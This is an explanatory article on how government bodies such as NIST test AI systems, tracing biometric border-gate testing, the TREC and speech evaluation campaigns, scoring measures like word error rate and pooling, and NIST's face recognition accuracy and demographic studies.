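# How government testing of AI moved from fixed benchmarks to tests in settings of use

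## What do governments test when they test AI?

In government testing of artificial intelligence (AI), a public body, or someone working for it, measures how well AI systems work and what harm they can do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science, began this testing in the late 1960s with computers that match fingerprints. According to NIST's overview *AI measurement and evaluation*, the agency has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems. These have typically measured accuracy and robustness, meaning how well accuracy holds up when conditions change.

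An evaluation programme is a continuing series of tests that a public body runs or commissions, using methods it publishes. Some programmes test a component, which is one technical part of a system, such as a speech recogniser, a language model or software that compares two faces. Others test an application, the whole product that a person uses. A chatbot application includes the language model, the operator's standing instructions, the data sources it can search and its safeguards. US agencies call all these activities TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

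The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has the longest-running testing programmes. In 2024 it added ARIA, in which people try out whole applications. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models for national-security risks such as help with cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's technology department, tests advanced models for similar risks, sometimes jointly with CAISI. Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), set up the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that develops testing methods and tools with companies.

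### Evaluation, certification and audit

A developer that tests its own product chooses the data, the measure of success and what to publish. In an evaluation programme, someone else makes those choices. *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems*, a 2000 paper by Phillips, Martin, Wilson and Przybocki of NIST, covers systems that recognise people by face, voice or fingerprint. The paper says that evaluating them typically requires an independent party to design the test, collect the data, run the test and analyse the results. It also insists on blind data, which testers withhold from the developers. Developers who have already seen the test items can adjust a system to fit them, and a good score then proves only skill at tuning. Language models are trained on huge quantities of internet text, so test items or close copies can end up in the training data by accident and inflate the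 score, a problem researchers call contamination.

NIST has kept evaluation, which measures a product's performance, separate from certification, which establishes that a product meets a stated requirement. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress told the agency to develop and certify a standard for verifying the identity of visa applicants. According to *Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing* (Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield, 2010), NIST certified only the systems' accuracy on its test datasets. It did not certify that any system met the needs of a particular government use, because those needs depend on matters outside the test, such as image quality, cost and response time.

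An audit examines how an organisation has behaved, often through its records, and may not involve any new measurement of the technology. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, has reviewed face recognition at US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) in this way. It looked at how far CBP had incorporated privacy principles and assessed the technology's accuracy.

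### The parts of a border gate

An automated passport gate is a good example because testers have studied such gates and their parts at every level. Nuppeney and Breitenstein's *EasyPASS* describes the gates that the German government began trying out at Frankfurt Airport in 2009. The traveller lays a passport on a reader beside the entry door, and the reader checks the document and copies the photograph from its chip. A camera in the exit door photographs the traveller's face, and software compares the two pictures. If they match and the other checks raise no problem, the traveller can cross. Gates of this kind send rejected travellers to an officer.

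The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score *s*, and the operator of the gate chooses a threshold *t*, so that the pair counts as a match when *s* ≥ *t*. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine passport holders whom the gate turns away, and the false acceptance rate is the share of impostors whom it lets through. Raising *t* keeps out more impostors but also turns away more genuine passport holders. If *t* is high enough, the gate rejects everybody and its false acceptance rate is zero, so either error rate means little without the other. Phillips and colleagues contrast a cash machine, where the bank's main worry is annoying its customers, with a secure area, where the main worry is letting in the wrong person.

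The application is the gate with all its components working together, and the matching software is only one of them. Vemury (2022), in *Biometric and Identity Technology Testing and Standards Activities*, a presentation from the US Department of Homeland Security, lists others: the camera, the program that finds a face in the picture, the check that the face belongs to a live person, the decision rule, the stored reference images and the human who settles doubtful cases. Vemury warns that many of these may never be formally evaluated.

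An application's deployment context includes its users, their goals and tasks, the organisation that runs the system and the physical surroundings. The National Research Council's *Biometric Recognition* (2010) compares a system at a border with one at the door of a gym. Gym members want to get in and know the system is there, and speed probably matters little. Travellers have had little practice and may not be motivated, yet the border needs both high speed and low error rates. Matching software that works well at the gym could therefore work badly at the border.

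Phillips and colleagues distinguished three ways of testing such a system, which they named technology, scenario and operational evaluation. The terms remained in use, and international standards now cover all three kinds of test. ISO/IEC (2007) covers technology and scenario tests, and ISO/IEC (2012) covers operational ones.

### The matching software on stored photographs

A technology test runs a component on material already collected. For the gate, testers assemble a database of face photographs in which some people appear more than once, and developers submit their matching software. Every program compares the same pairs of photographs. This is a fixed-dataset test, or benchmark, which scores a system's outputs on inputs chosen in advance. A shared task is a campaign in which many teams run their systems on the same data under the same scoring.

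Tests of this kind show which program is ahead and how fast the field is improving. They can also use far more faces than a hall could hold, which makes rare errors easier to measure. But the photographs have to be of the right difficulty. If they are too easy, every program scores close to 100 per cent and nobody can tell the programs apart. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) calls this the "Three Bears" rule, after the Goldilocks story.

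A benchmark score depends on the test database as much as on the software. Wayman and colleagues point to a NIST fingerprint test in which one program did better on the first of two government databases than on the second, while a rival program did the reverse. Nobody could predict from such results even whether a program's score would rise or fall on new data. Test databases may also leave out the blank or poor-quality images that a system at a real gate has to process. White, Dunn and colleagues, who studied the screening of passport applications for fraud, note that benchmarks also don't account for mistakes by the human operators who work with the software.

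The answer key, which records which photographs show the same person, also contains errors. NIST has estimated that about 1 label in 1,000 in government databases is wrong. Suppose the key lists 10,010 pairs as showing the same person, but 10 of them show different people. A flawless program will not match those 10, and the testers will count 10 errors in 10,010, a false non-match rate of about 0.1 per cent. Wayman and colleagues say that the best programs suffer most from this, because weaker ones are more likely to make the same mistakes as the key. In one evaluation, NIST cut off its graphs below an error rate of 0.1 per cent.

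### The whole gate in a mock hall

A scenario test puts the complete system in a staged version of its intended use, with volunteers as participants. Homeland Security runs these tests at its Maryland Test Facility. FedScoop reported that at one event there, 12 companies set up their equipment in side-by-side lanes, and more than 400 paid volunteers tried it over two weeks. In 2022, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally*, 575 volunteers spent 11 days testing 40 combinations of four camera systems and ten matching programs. The systems had to process small groups of travellers without photographing bystanders.

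Here testers can find faults that no database of photographs would show. Defense Daily reported that in an earlier round with face, iris and fingerprint equipment, only 12 of 97 combinations met the goals, and much of the difference came from which capture device was paired with which matching program. In Homeland Security's tests of a prototype for airport security lanes, the matching worked well, but the software that first has to find a face in the picture succeeded only 88 to 97 per cent of the time, according to ExecutiveGov (2025). Testers can also measure the time per person, which averaged 23 seconds in a staged test of an airport identity checkpoint with more than 1,600 volunteers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025).

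The weakness of scenario tests is that people behave differently from one day to the next. Wayman and colleagues describe two tests of hand-shape recognition devices at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. In 1991 both error rates were 0.2 per cent. In 1993, with nearly identical devices and the same threshold, both were 5 per cent. After the manufacturer asked why, an internal enquiry found that a single volunteer had caused the 25-fold increase by experimenting with where to place their hand, and the laboratory withdrew the report.

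Scenario tests also don't show how well a gate resists a determined attacker, because the volunteers playing impostors usually just claim to be somebody else and don't try to look like that person. Testing that requires red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system break its rules, for instance by holding up a printed photograph to the camera.

### The gate in service

An operational test measures one particular system in its real setting, with its ordinary users. *A Framework for Biometric and Interaction Performance Assessment of Automated Border Control* (Robertson, Guest and colleagues, 2016) describes a university study that used video of passengers using a new gate at Auckland Airport, though a government agency could run the same kind of test. During 18 hours of operation, 400 travellers made 449 attempts, and the gate rejected 82 of those attempts, or 18 per cent.

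Conventional reports would give only that figure, but the researchers also reviewed the footage of the 82 rejections. In 33 cases, the traveller had plainly made a mistake, mostly failing to face the camera or pulling the passport out too early. The researchers saw no mistake in the other 49 and attributed those rejections to the system or to travellers who were not eligible to use it. About 40 per cent of the rejections therefore came from behaviour that a test on stored photographs would not have included. Passages with mistakes also took longer, averaging 26 seconds compared with 10 seconds for those without.

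The study gives no false acceptance rate because the researchers had to assume that every traveller was genuine. Testers of systems in service generally lack the "ground truth", in this case knowledge of who was at the gate. Travellers who are wrongly rejected usually complain, and an officer can then check their passports, but impostors don't report that the gate let them through.

The Frankfurt project tried to get round this by simulating impostors. Its computers compared each traveller's live picture, taken under real airport lighting, with the passport photographs of other people. The method doesn't cover impostors who choose the passport of someone who looks like them, as real ones presumably would.

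Operational data can also lack demographic details. U.S. Customs and Border Protection does not record travellers' race, so it used citizenship as a stand-in when it checked whether matching worked equally well for different groups, according to its *Collection of Biometric Data from Aliens* (2025). In a mock hall, volunteers can state their race and testers can record skin tone, which is why Vemury assigns questions about such groups to scenario tests.

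### Validity and repeatability

Validity is the degree to which a test supports the conclusion drawn from it. A technology test strongly supports the claim that one program makes fewer errors than another on a given set of photographs, but it offers little support for the claim that a row of gates will clear a full flight of passengers in twenty minutes.

Repeatability is how close the results are when the same testers run the same test again with the same equipment, in the same place and within a short time. Testers achieve it by holding constant conditions that vary at a real border, such as the lighting or the way people stand, which means this variation can no longer influence the result. According to Mansfield and Wayman, technology tests are repeatable because the database is fixed, scenario tests are repeatable only as far as testers can control the staged setting, and operational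 tests are generally not repeatable.

Operational tests have limits, and other kinds of test can be valid too. A test needs some repeatability to have much validity, and a result that one volunteer can multiply by 25 supports no firm conclusion about the device. Operational results also depend on the setting and the people tested. The 18 per cent at Auckland applies to one model of gate and a particular crowd of Australians and New Zealanders, and the National Research Council urges "great caution" in carrying results from one environment or population to another.

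Results from one kind of test also can't be converted into results from another. In a technology test, a false non-match is a failure on a single pair of photographs. In a mock hall, a false rejection may follow several attempts by a cooperative volunteer, and at a real gate it may happen because a passenger was looking at the floor. Wayman and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of test measure different quantities. Both measurements can therefore be correct when software rarely fails on stored photographs but a gate that uses it often turns people away.

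Cost usually determines which tests come first. Phillips and colleagues held that most commercial biometric products need an evaluation under operational conditions for each use, but that buyers should first run cheaper tests to rule out clearly unsuitable products. Agencies then tend to cite several kinds of evidence together. In its 2025 rule on photographing foreign travellers, CBP reports that its software supplier ranks among the top five in most categories of tests of matching software run by NIST, an outside body. CBP, which runs the working system, adds its own estimates that the system has a correct acceptance rate of at least 98 per cent and a false acceptance rate of 0.02 per cent.

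## How does a shared test on a fixed dataset work, and where did it come from?

NIST's first AI tests dealt with fingerprints, but the shared task took its present form in research on speech and language. American funders had largely stopped supporting that research by 1970. When they resumed funding it in the mid-1980s, they wanted regular scored tests in return.

### Why the funders withdrew

In April 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories. Its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, found "no machine translation of general scientific text" and no immediate prospect of any, as Nelson (1967) reported in *Science*. By then only a few American institutions still had machine translation projects, including Georgetown University and the CIA.

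The report's main text ran to just 34 pages. Hutchins (1996) considers some of its twenty appendices equally influential, particularly an evaluation study by John Carroll. In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the speech recognition pioneer, Liberman (2010) writes that the report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation, although the committee had recommended basic research on language and computers instead.

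Pierce turned to speech recognition in a 1969 letter to an acoustics journal. He complained that researchers built elaborate systems that either did very little or failed for obscure reasons, so nobody learned anything reliable from them. He called such work "an experience, not an experiment". He also accused the field of attracting money through glamour and deceit. Liberman thinks the letter did even more damage than the ALPAC report. Most American researchers avoided speech recognition or kept to very limited problems, such as recognising single words from a small vocabulary spoken by a known person.

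Pierce wanted engineers to wait until scientists understood language better. Fred Jelinek, who began working on speech at IBM in 1972, found another way to make the work experimental. His group gave each algorithm the same training material and the same test material, then scored the results with a fixed measure that a computer could calculate. This showed which algorithm made fewer mistakes, even if nobody could fully explain why.

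### Money in exchange for scores

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, took up the idea in 1986. Charles Wayne, who was starting a speech recognition programme there, extended the comparison from algorithms to whole research groups, which all received the same data and the same automatic scoring. Church and Hestness (2019) argue in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that no other kind of programme could have won funding in America at the time. According to a conference abstract from AAAS (2011), the American science association, the method began as an attempt to guard against fraud. At first, many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten.

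NIST began supplying test sets and rules for the speech programme in 1987. In 1988, a US Navy research centre started the Message Understanding Conferences, a similar series for text, with DARPA's support. Each team received sample military messages and a description of the facts to extract from them. Shortly before the conference, the organisers sent new messages, which the teams had to process without changing their systems. The organisers then compared the output with an answer key prepared by hand.

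The lack of a large enough dataset held back both search engine research and its commercial use. According to Soboroff's *Shared Data and Community Evaluations*, Cyril Cleverdon's "Cranfield" collection from the 1960s, possibly the first dataset for measuring search, held 1,400 abstracts from aerospace journals and 200 queries. By 1990 the largest collection in common use still had only about 12,000 documents. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) describes how DIALOG, a company selling online searches, hesitated in the late 1980s to adopt promising university methods because nobody had tried them on large collections.

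DARPA then asked NIST for a collection of about a million documents, which NIST says was 100 times the size of any other public collection at the time. Donna Harman of NIST led the work and delivered roughly 750,000 documents in 1991. They filled two gigabytes, when a disk big enough to hold and search them cost about $10,000. Harman proposed giving the collection to all researchers and holding a workshop to compare their systems. Her proposal led to the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which first met in 1992 with 25 organisations taking part.

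### A year at TREC

TREC consists of "tracks", each with its own task, data and scoring method. It runs on a yearly cycle, which Rowe and colleagues describe month by month. Researchers propose new tracks at the November workshop, and in December a programme committee chooses among them and invites teams to take part. Over the following months, NIST and the track leaders write the evaluation plan, which covers what the systems must do, which documents and queries to use, and how to score the answers.

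The teams receive the documents around March. They can practice on queries from earlier years, which NIST publishes with the correct answers. NIST holds back the new queries, which are the blind data, until May or June. Teams then have six to eight weeks to run their systems and submit the results, usually a ranked list of documents for each query. This leaves little time for changes, so teams need to have their systems ready beforehand.

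Assessors judge the results over the summer. NIST often hires former intelligence analysts for this, but some tracks need specialists. The leader of a genetics track, for example, got a separate research grant to pay for experts. The teams get their scores in September or October and meet in November, usually for about two days, to discuss what worked and what failed. NIST tells them not to advertise themselves as "the best at TREC".

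The discussion also feeds into the next year's tasks. TREC began with two tasks. In one, systems answered new queries about a fixed collection, and in the other they matched a stream of new documents to standing queries. By 2000, TREC had ended both and focused on others, such as web pages, video and questions that need a short answer. Soboroff says that having many teams work on the same data also exposed its faults, and the organisers could use what they learned in the next dataset.

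Organisers can only use data that they are allowed to share. Privacy law made it hard to collect ordinary email for a track on spam, so the organisers used messages that had become public during the investigation of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. One company's email is convenient for a repeatable test, but it may not resemble the email that other people receive.

### Counting wrong words

Speech tests compare a recogniser's output with an accurate transcript, called the reference. NIST's standard measure, as defined in *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, is the word error rate:

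word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

Suppose a newsreader says "the minister will meet the union leaders again on Friday", which is ten words, and the recogniser produces "the minister will meet union leaders again on fry day". The recogniser has deleted the second "the", substituted "fry" for "Friday" and inserted "day". The word error rate is the three errors divided by the ten words spoken, or 30 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent because a recogniser can insert any number of extra words. If the newsreader says only "yes" and the recogniser produces "guess it is", the one substitution and two insertions give a rate of 300 per cent.

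The calculation is easy, and nobody can dispute the result once everybody accepts the transcript. But it gives every word the same weight. If a recogniser drops "not" from "the minister will not resign", its error rate is 20 per cent, the same as if it had dropped "the".

How much the errors matter depends on how people use the transcript. NIST studied one use in 1998, when teams at TREC searched about 100 hours of broadcast news. The search system that did best on perfect transcripts lost only about a tenth of its score when it worked from a recogniser's transcripts. NIST also found that the error rate on names and similar items tracked search quality more closely than the other error measures it tried. So a recogniser with a mediocre overall error rate could still be good enough for finding news stories if it got the names right.

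Word error rate also assumes that there is one correct answer. This is nearly true of a transcript but not of a translation, because two good translators will choose different words. According to NIST's *Past Projects*, for a DARPA translation programme that ran from 2006 to 2011, NIST counted the edits needed to make the output fluent and accurate. This method allows for different wordings, but it brings back the human judgement and expense that automatic scoring had avoided.

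### Pooling search results

To score a search engine fully, testers need to know which documents in the collection are relevant. The Cranfield collection was small enough for people to check every document. Soboroff, Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Multimedia and Language Tasks*, calculate that checking a modern collection of 733 million web pages at 30 seconds a page would take almost 700 years for a single query. Even for the first TREC collection, one assessor working at that speed for 40 hours a week would need three years per query.

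TREC's solution was pooling, a method Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen had proposed in Britain in 1975. They never found the money to build their own large collection. The organisers take the top results from every system, typically the first 100, and merge them into one pool, removing duplicates. Assessors judge only the documents in the pool, and the scoring treats everything else as irrelevant.

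In a small example, the pool combines the top three results from each of three systems. System A returns documents 1, 2 and 3, in that order. System B returns 2, 4 and 5, and system C returns 6, 1 and 4. Of the six documents in the pool, the assessors find four relevant (1, 2, 4 and 5).

Many TREC tracks then use a measure called average precision. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant. The scorer goes down a system's list, calculates the precision at each relevant document, adds these values and divides by the number of relevant documents known to exist. System C's first document is irrelevant, but its second and third are relevant, so precision is 1/2 at the second and 2/3 at the third. Its average precision is (1/2 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.29. System A also found two relevant documents but put them first, so it gets (1 + 1) / 4, or 0.50. The mean average precision is the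 average of a system's scores over all the queries.

Suppose a new system, D, arrives a year later and returns documents 7, 8 and 1. Documents 7 and 8 are relevant, but no earlier system found them and no assessor has read them.

| System | Top three results | Score using the pool | Score if assessors had read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| B | 2, 4, 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
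| C | 6, 1, 4 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| D | 7, 8, 1 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

System D is as good as system B but comes last by a wide margin. The older systems also score too high, because the scorer counts only four of the six relevant documents. A system that works in a new way is at the greatest risk of being underrated, since it is the most likely to find documents the others missed.

A real pool is much deeper and draws on many more systems, so such an extreme result is unlikely. Soboroff and colleagues stress that pooling needs a wide range of systems. This is one reason NIST wanted to open TREC to teams worldwide, although DARPA's evaluations were traditionally closed. The researchers say pooling is in many cases a reasonable alternative to judging every document, and they cite studies in which it compared well with statistical sampling.

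Pooling is also of little use when a collection has no fixed boundary. Rowe and colleagues note that web search companies cannot calculate recall, the share of all relevant documents that a system finds, because they don't search a finite set. Even a perfect relevance score doesn't show whether people would finish their work faster, so researchers have had to test that separately with users.

### What the campaigns achieved

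The best system in NIST's 1995 trial on a radio business programme had a word error rate of 27 per cent. In the 1998 test on broadcast news, the best rate was 13.5 per cent. The two tests used different recordings, so the halving is only a rough guide to progress. NIST had also made the task harder over the years. Earlier tests had used newspaper text read aloud, without the background music, telephone lines and unrehearsed speech of real broadcasts.

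The 1998 test also measured speed. The most accurate system took about 2,000 hours to process one hour of speech. Teams could also enter systems that took less than ten hours per hour of speech. The best of these had an error rate of 16.1 per cent, but it would have been more useful to a broadcaster than the slower, more accurate system.

Progress in search is easier to isolate because the researchers Buckley, Singhal and Mitra kept the data constant. They ran successive versions of systems on the original 1992 collection and found that most had improved significantly by 1997. Their own system, SMART, gained 20 to 25 per cent a year on average. These results are good evidence of improvement on this kind of task, although developers had years to get to know the collection.

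The pace did not last in every area. In 2004 Information Today reported one search scholar's view that improvements at TREC had hit a "glass ceiling" over the previous four or five years, with more teams matching the earlier leaders but none surpassing them. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, credited TREC with having "revitalized research on information retrieval". But he told Rowe and colleagues that its influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s, when its collections became much smaller than those of the search companies.

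Some results did reach the market. Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was looking for search techniques around 1994 and found a formula that a colleague had published at TREC. The formula became the basis of Inktomi, an early web search engine.

European groups took part from early on and later set up their own campaigns. In the 1998 speech test, IBM's system had the lowest error rate, but the systems from Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI were statistically level with it. In 2000, a TREC track on searching across languages became an independent European campaign, the Cross Language Evaluation Forum (CLEF). Japan and India started similar series for Asian languages. NIST ran CLEAR, a series on detecting and tracking people and vehicles, which brought together researchers from an American intelligence programme and an EU-funded one. For TREC's video offshoot,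 the British Home Office supplied airport security footage, which NIST used until 2017 to test whether software could spot particular events.

It is hard to say how much of the progress came from the tests. A summary published by AAAI, an association of AI researchers, credits DARPA's common tasks but also its steady funding, larger datasets and faster computers. The National Academies' *Information Access Division* (2021), an outside review of NIST's work, says only that NIST's evaluations "helped drive" the advances in speech recognition. Liberman argues, plausibly, that common scoring let researchers recognise and keep a great many small improvements, which added up over decades without any major breakthrough.

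### What TREC was worth

NIST hired RTI International, a research institute, to assess TREC's economic value. Rowe and colleagues at RTI estimated that each dollar spent on TREC between 1991 and 2009 brought researchers $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits.

TREC's data and papers have no market price, so the study relied on a survey technique called contingent valuation, in which people say what something is worth to them. It took the form of a bidding game. The survey asked each respondent whether TREC had contributed at least *Y* dollars of value to their organisation's research, where

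*Y* = (*M* + *N* × *R* × *V* × *P*) × *X*

*M* is the yearly fee for joining a data-sharing consortium, about $20,000 for a university and $200,000 for a company. *N* is the number of people in the organisation who work on search, *R* is the share of them whose work the respondent knows, and *V* is the yearly cost of one such person, about $146,000. *X* is the number of years the organisation has used TREC. *P* is a percentage that starts at 50. The survey raised *P* to 70 if the respondent said yes and lowered it to 25 if the respondent said no. The question was repeated with a new *P* until the answer changed.

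If a university group of five had used TREC for ten years and the respondent knew everyone's work, the first question would be whether TREC had been worth (20,000 + 5 × 1 × 146,000 × 0.5) × 10, or about $3.9 million. If the respondent said no, the figure would drop to about $2 million.

The answers added up to $105 million. Rowe and colleagues then estimated the benefits to organisations that had not responded, in proportion to their research spending, which raised the total to $153 million. The costs were about $29 million for running TREC and $1 million for fees and travel. After discounting all amounts by 7 per cent a year, they got benefit-to-cost ratios of 3.35 for the respondents alone and 5.07 with the others included. One sentence in the study puts the cost of running TREC at $41.7 million, but its tables give $29 million, as does *Information about Information* (Link, Rowe and Wood,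 2011).

These figures depend on a small sample. The survey drew 404 responses, but the calculation used only the 93 people who said they worked for American organisations. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that many respondents probably took part because they had benefited from TREC. Companies accounted for $90 million of the $105 million, yet only 28 of the respondents worked for companies. The opening bid, which was higher for organisations with more staff, may also have influenced the answers, a known weakness of bidding games. The costs leave out the time teams spent taking part, on the grounds that they would have been doing research anyway.

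On the other hand, the study counted no benefits to the public. Respondents' estimates implied that finding things on the web took about half as long in 2009 as in 1999, and respondents credited TREC with 32 per cent of the improvement. That would have saved American internet users up to 3.15 billion hours. Rowe and colleagues left this saving out of the ratio because they considered the estimates highly subjective. The study makes a reasonable case that TREC repaid its cost, but the ratio of 3.35 is much less precise than its two decimal places suggest.

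### Why funders kept paying

TREC cost about $1.5 million a year, shared among NIST, DARPA, other agencies and some outside organisations. It let funders compare dozens of systems on equal terms. NIST paid once for data that no single team could have afforded, and anybody could use it afterwards. Newcomers could also enter the field more easily, because they didn't have to invent a task or build a dataset first.

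If one group's scores stayed flat while others improved on the same data, a programme manager could also see within a year that its approach was failing, long before anybody had a product to try. Researchers benefited from each other's failures too. A representative of a large search company told Rowe and colleagues that he had dropped several lines of research after learning at TREC that they were unpromising. Liberman adds that steadily improving scores helped to justify decades of stable funding for speech and language technology, even when there was no successful product.

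The same habits can narrow a field. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s but standard a decade later. They worry that publication now depends almost entirely on scores, and that researchers who report a better score no longer feel obliged to explain how they got it.

By 2021, companies and research groups were also setting up their own public challenges, often with leaderboards that ranked new entries as they came in, so NIST was no longer the obvious place to hold such a contest. The National Academies advised NIST's search and speech groups to use such leaderboards where they suited the task, as the agency's image group already did, because a yearly workshop was slow for such fast-changing technology.

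## What did government tests of face recognition measure, and what did they leave out?

Governments have tested face recognition on stored photographs, in mock halls and on city streets. US agencies ran most of the tests on photographs and in mock halls, and British police forces ran many of the street tests.

### From FERET to FRTE

FERET (Face Recognition Technology) was a US government programme of the 1990s. The organisers gave research groups one set of photographs for developing their systems, then tested the systems on 3,816 images they had held back. The last round ended in March 1997. With the false alarm rate set at 2 per cent, the best software in that round rejected only 0.4 per cent of pairs of photographs of the same person when both were taken on the same day in the same lighting. The figure rose to 9 per cent when the lighting changed and to 43 per cent when the photographs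 were taken more than a year and a half apart. According to *An Introduction to Evaluating Biometric Systems*, recognition became ineffective once the head had turned by 45 degrees.

The Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) followed in 2000 and covered commercial products. NIST first ran it in separate rounds, then began a continuous test in 2017. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, Grother and Ngan (2017) promised to update their results as new algorithms came in. NIST now calls the series the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) and runs a related series on tasks such as estimating a person's age.

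In FRTE, developers send their software to NIST, whereas in TREC, NIST sends data to the teams. NIST runs the face recognition software on its own computers, using photographs that the developers never see. This lets NIST reuse the same photographs for years and protects the privacy of the people in them, many of whom had to be photographed for a visa or by the police.

The collections were very large but contained mistakes. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, searched 26.6 million fairly well-controlled photographs of 12.3 million people, along with three smaller sets of more casual pictures. NIST (2021) later removed some images that should never have been in the test, including tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the person. Removing them lowered every algorithm's measured miss rate without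 any change to the software.

By July 2024 a leading program from the Japanese company NEC missed the right person in 0.15 per cent of searches at a set false positive rate, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2025 the American company ROC did slightly better on a different task, finding airport and kiosk photographs in a database of 1.6 million faces. Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithms consistent performance in NIST tests* gives its miss rate as just below 0.001 per cent, but NIST usually prints this rate as a proportion, so the true figure is probably 0.1 per cent.

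Suppliers advertise such results. In August 2026, for example, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced "top performance" in the latest round. But NIST states in its reports that naming a product does not mean NIST recommends it.

### Two error rates and one threshold

With the similarity score *s* and the threshold *t* defined as for the passport gate, NIST measures two kinds of error:

false match rate = pairs of different people with *s* ≥ *t* / all pairs of different people

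false non-match rate = pairs of the same person with *s* < *t* / all pairs of the same person

Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. A gate makes one comparison per traveller, so these rates describe it fairly directly. Police usually compare one photograph with a whole gallery, so testers count searches instead of pairs. The true identification rate is the share of people in the gallery whom the software finds. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return someone.

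Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), measured this trade-off in software that British police use to search custody photographs. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software with a gallery of about 180,000 images. The figures below are its results converted to counts per 1,000 searches.

| Threshold | Misses per 1,000 searches for people in the gallery | Searches returning a wrong person, per 1,000 for people not in the gallery |
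|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds fewer than one extra person in 100, but raises the share of searches that produce a wrong suspect from about one in 37 to one in three. Thresholds from different products are not comparable because each company uses its own scale.

Even a tiny false match rate can produce many false matches in a large gallery. If the false match rate is *f* and the gallery holds *N* photographs, a search for someone who isn't in it will return *N* × *f* false matches on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, if the comparisons are independent. If *f* is one in a million, such a search of 12 million photographs will return 12 false matches on average. With a street camera and a watchlist of only 10,000, the same rate gives each passer-by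 about a 1 per cent chance of a false match, or roughly 300 false alerts in a crowd of 30,000. Reducing that to five would require a false match rate of about one in 60 million.

Real comparisons are not independent, since some people resemble many others. In one of the laboratory's later tests, three volunteers out of about 400 accounted for all seven false alerts at the main setting. So an average error rate can hide the fact that the system repeatedly misidentifies a few people.

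### The demographic study of 2019

In December 2019 NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), its main study of whether these errors affect everyone equally. NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US police mugshots, applications for visas and immigration benefits, and border crossings.

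False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. On the application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. On the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women generally had more false matches than men. Axios' *Law enforcement's rising problem* (2019) pointed out that independent researchers had long known of such differences, but a finding from NIST carried more weight because the government had put the agency in charge of AI standards.

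The effect of a 100-fold difference in false match rates depends on the use. If the rate is one in a million for one group and one in 10,000 for another, both may be acceptable for unlocking a phone. But if each face is compared with a watchlist of 10,000 people, the system would falsely flag members of the first group about 1% of the time and members of the second more than half the time.

But several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data matters. Some one-to-many algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* counts six suppliers in this group. The association represents companies that sell security equipment, but it is right that a buyer can choose a product with small differences,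 and that an average over 189 algorithms doesn't show how any one of them performs. NIST now publishes the differences for each algorithm in a table on *FRTE Demographics*, which it last updated in March 2025.

NIST had no control over how the photographs were taken, which affected the results. On mugshots, which police take with standard lighting, Black people had some of the lowest false non-match rates. On border photographs, which are of poorer quality, people born in Africa and the Caribbean had higher rates. Grother and colleagues attributed the reversal to image quality. The same software could therefore miss more or fewer Black people depending on the camera and lighting.

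The study also measured only the software's output. It did not cover whom the police put on a watchlist, how an operator judges a possible match or what an officer then does. The Security Industry Association argues that trained analysts are one reason demographic differences have not caused visible harm in high-risk American uses. Analysts may catch many errors, but they may also trust the computer too much, and NIST's figures don't measure which happens more often.

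### Cameras in a mock hall

Homeland Security's tests in Maryland fill one of these gaps, the camera. Because the testers know who every volunteer is, they can tell a failure to capture a usable picture from a failure to match it. A station can identify only the people it photographs successfully. If the camera captures 90 of every 100 people and the software matches 99 per cent of those, the station identifies 89, and perfect software would raise this only to 90. The camera was also the weak point in the department's prototype for airport security lanes.

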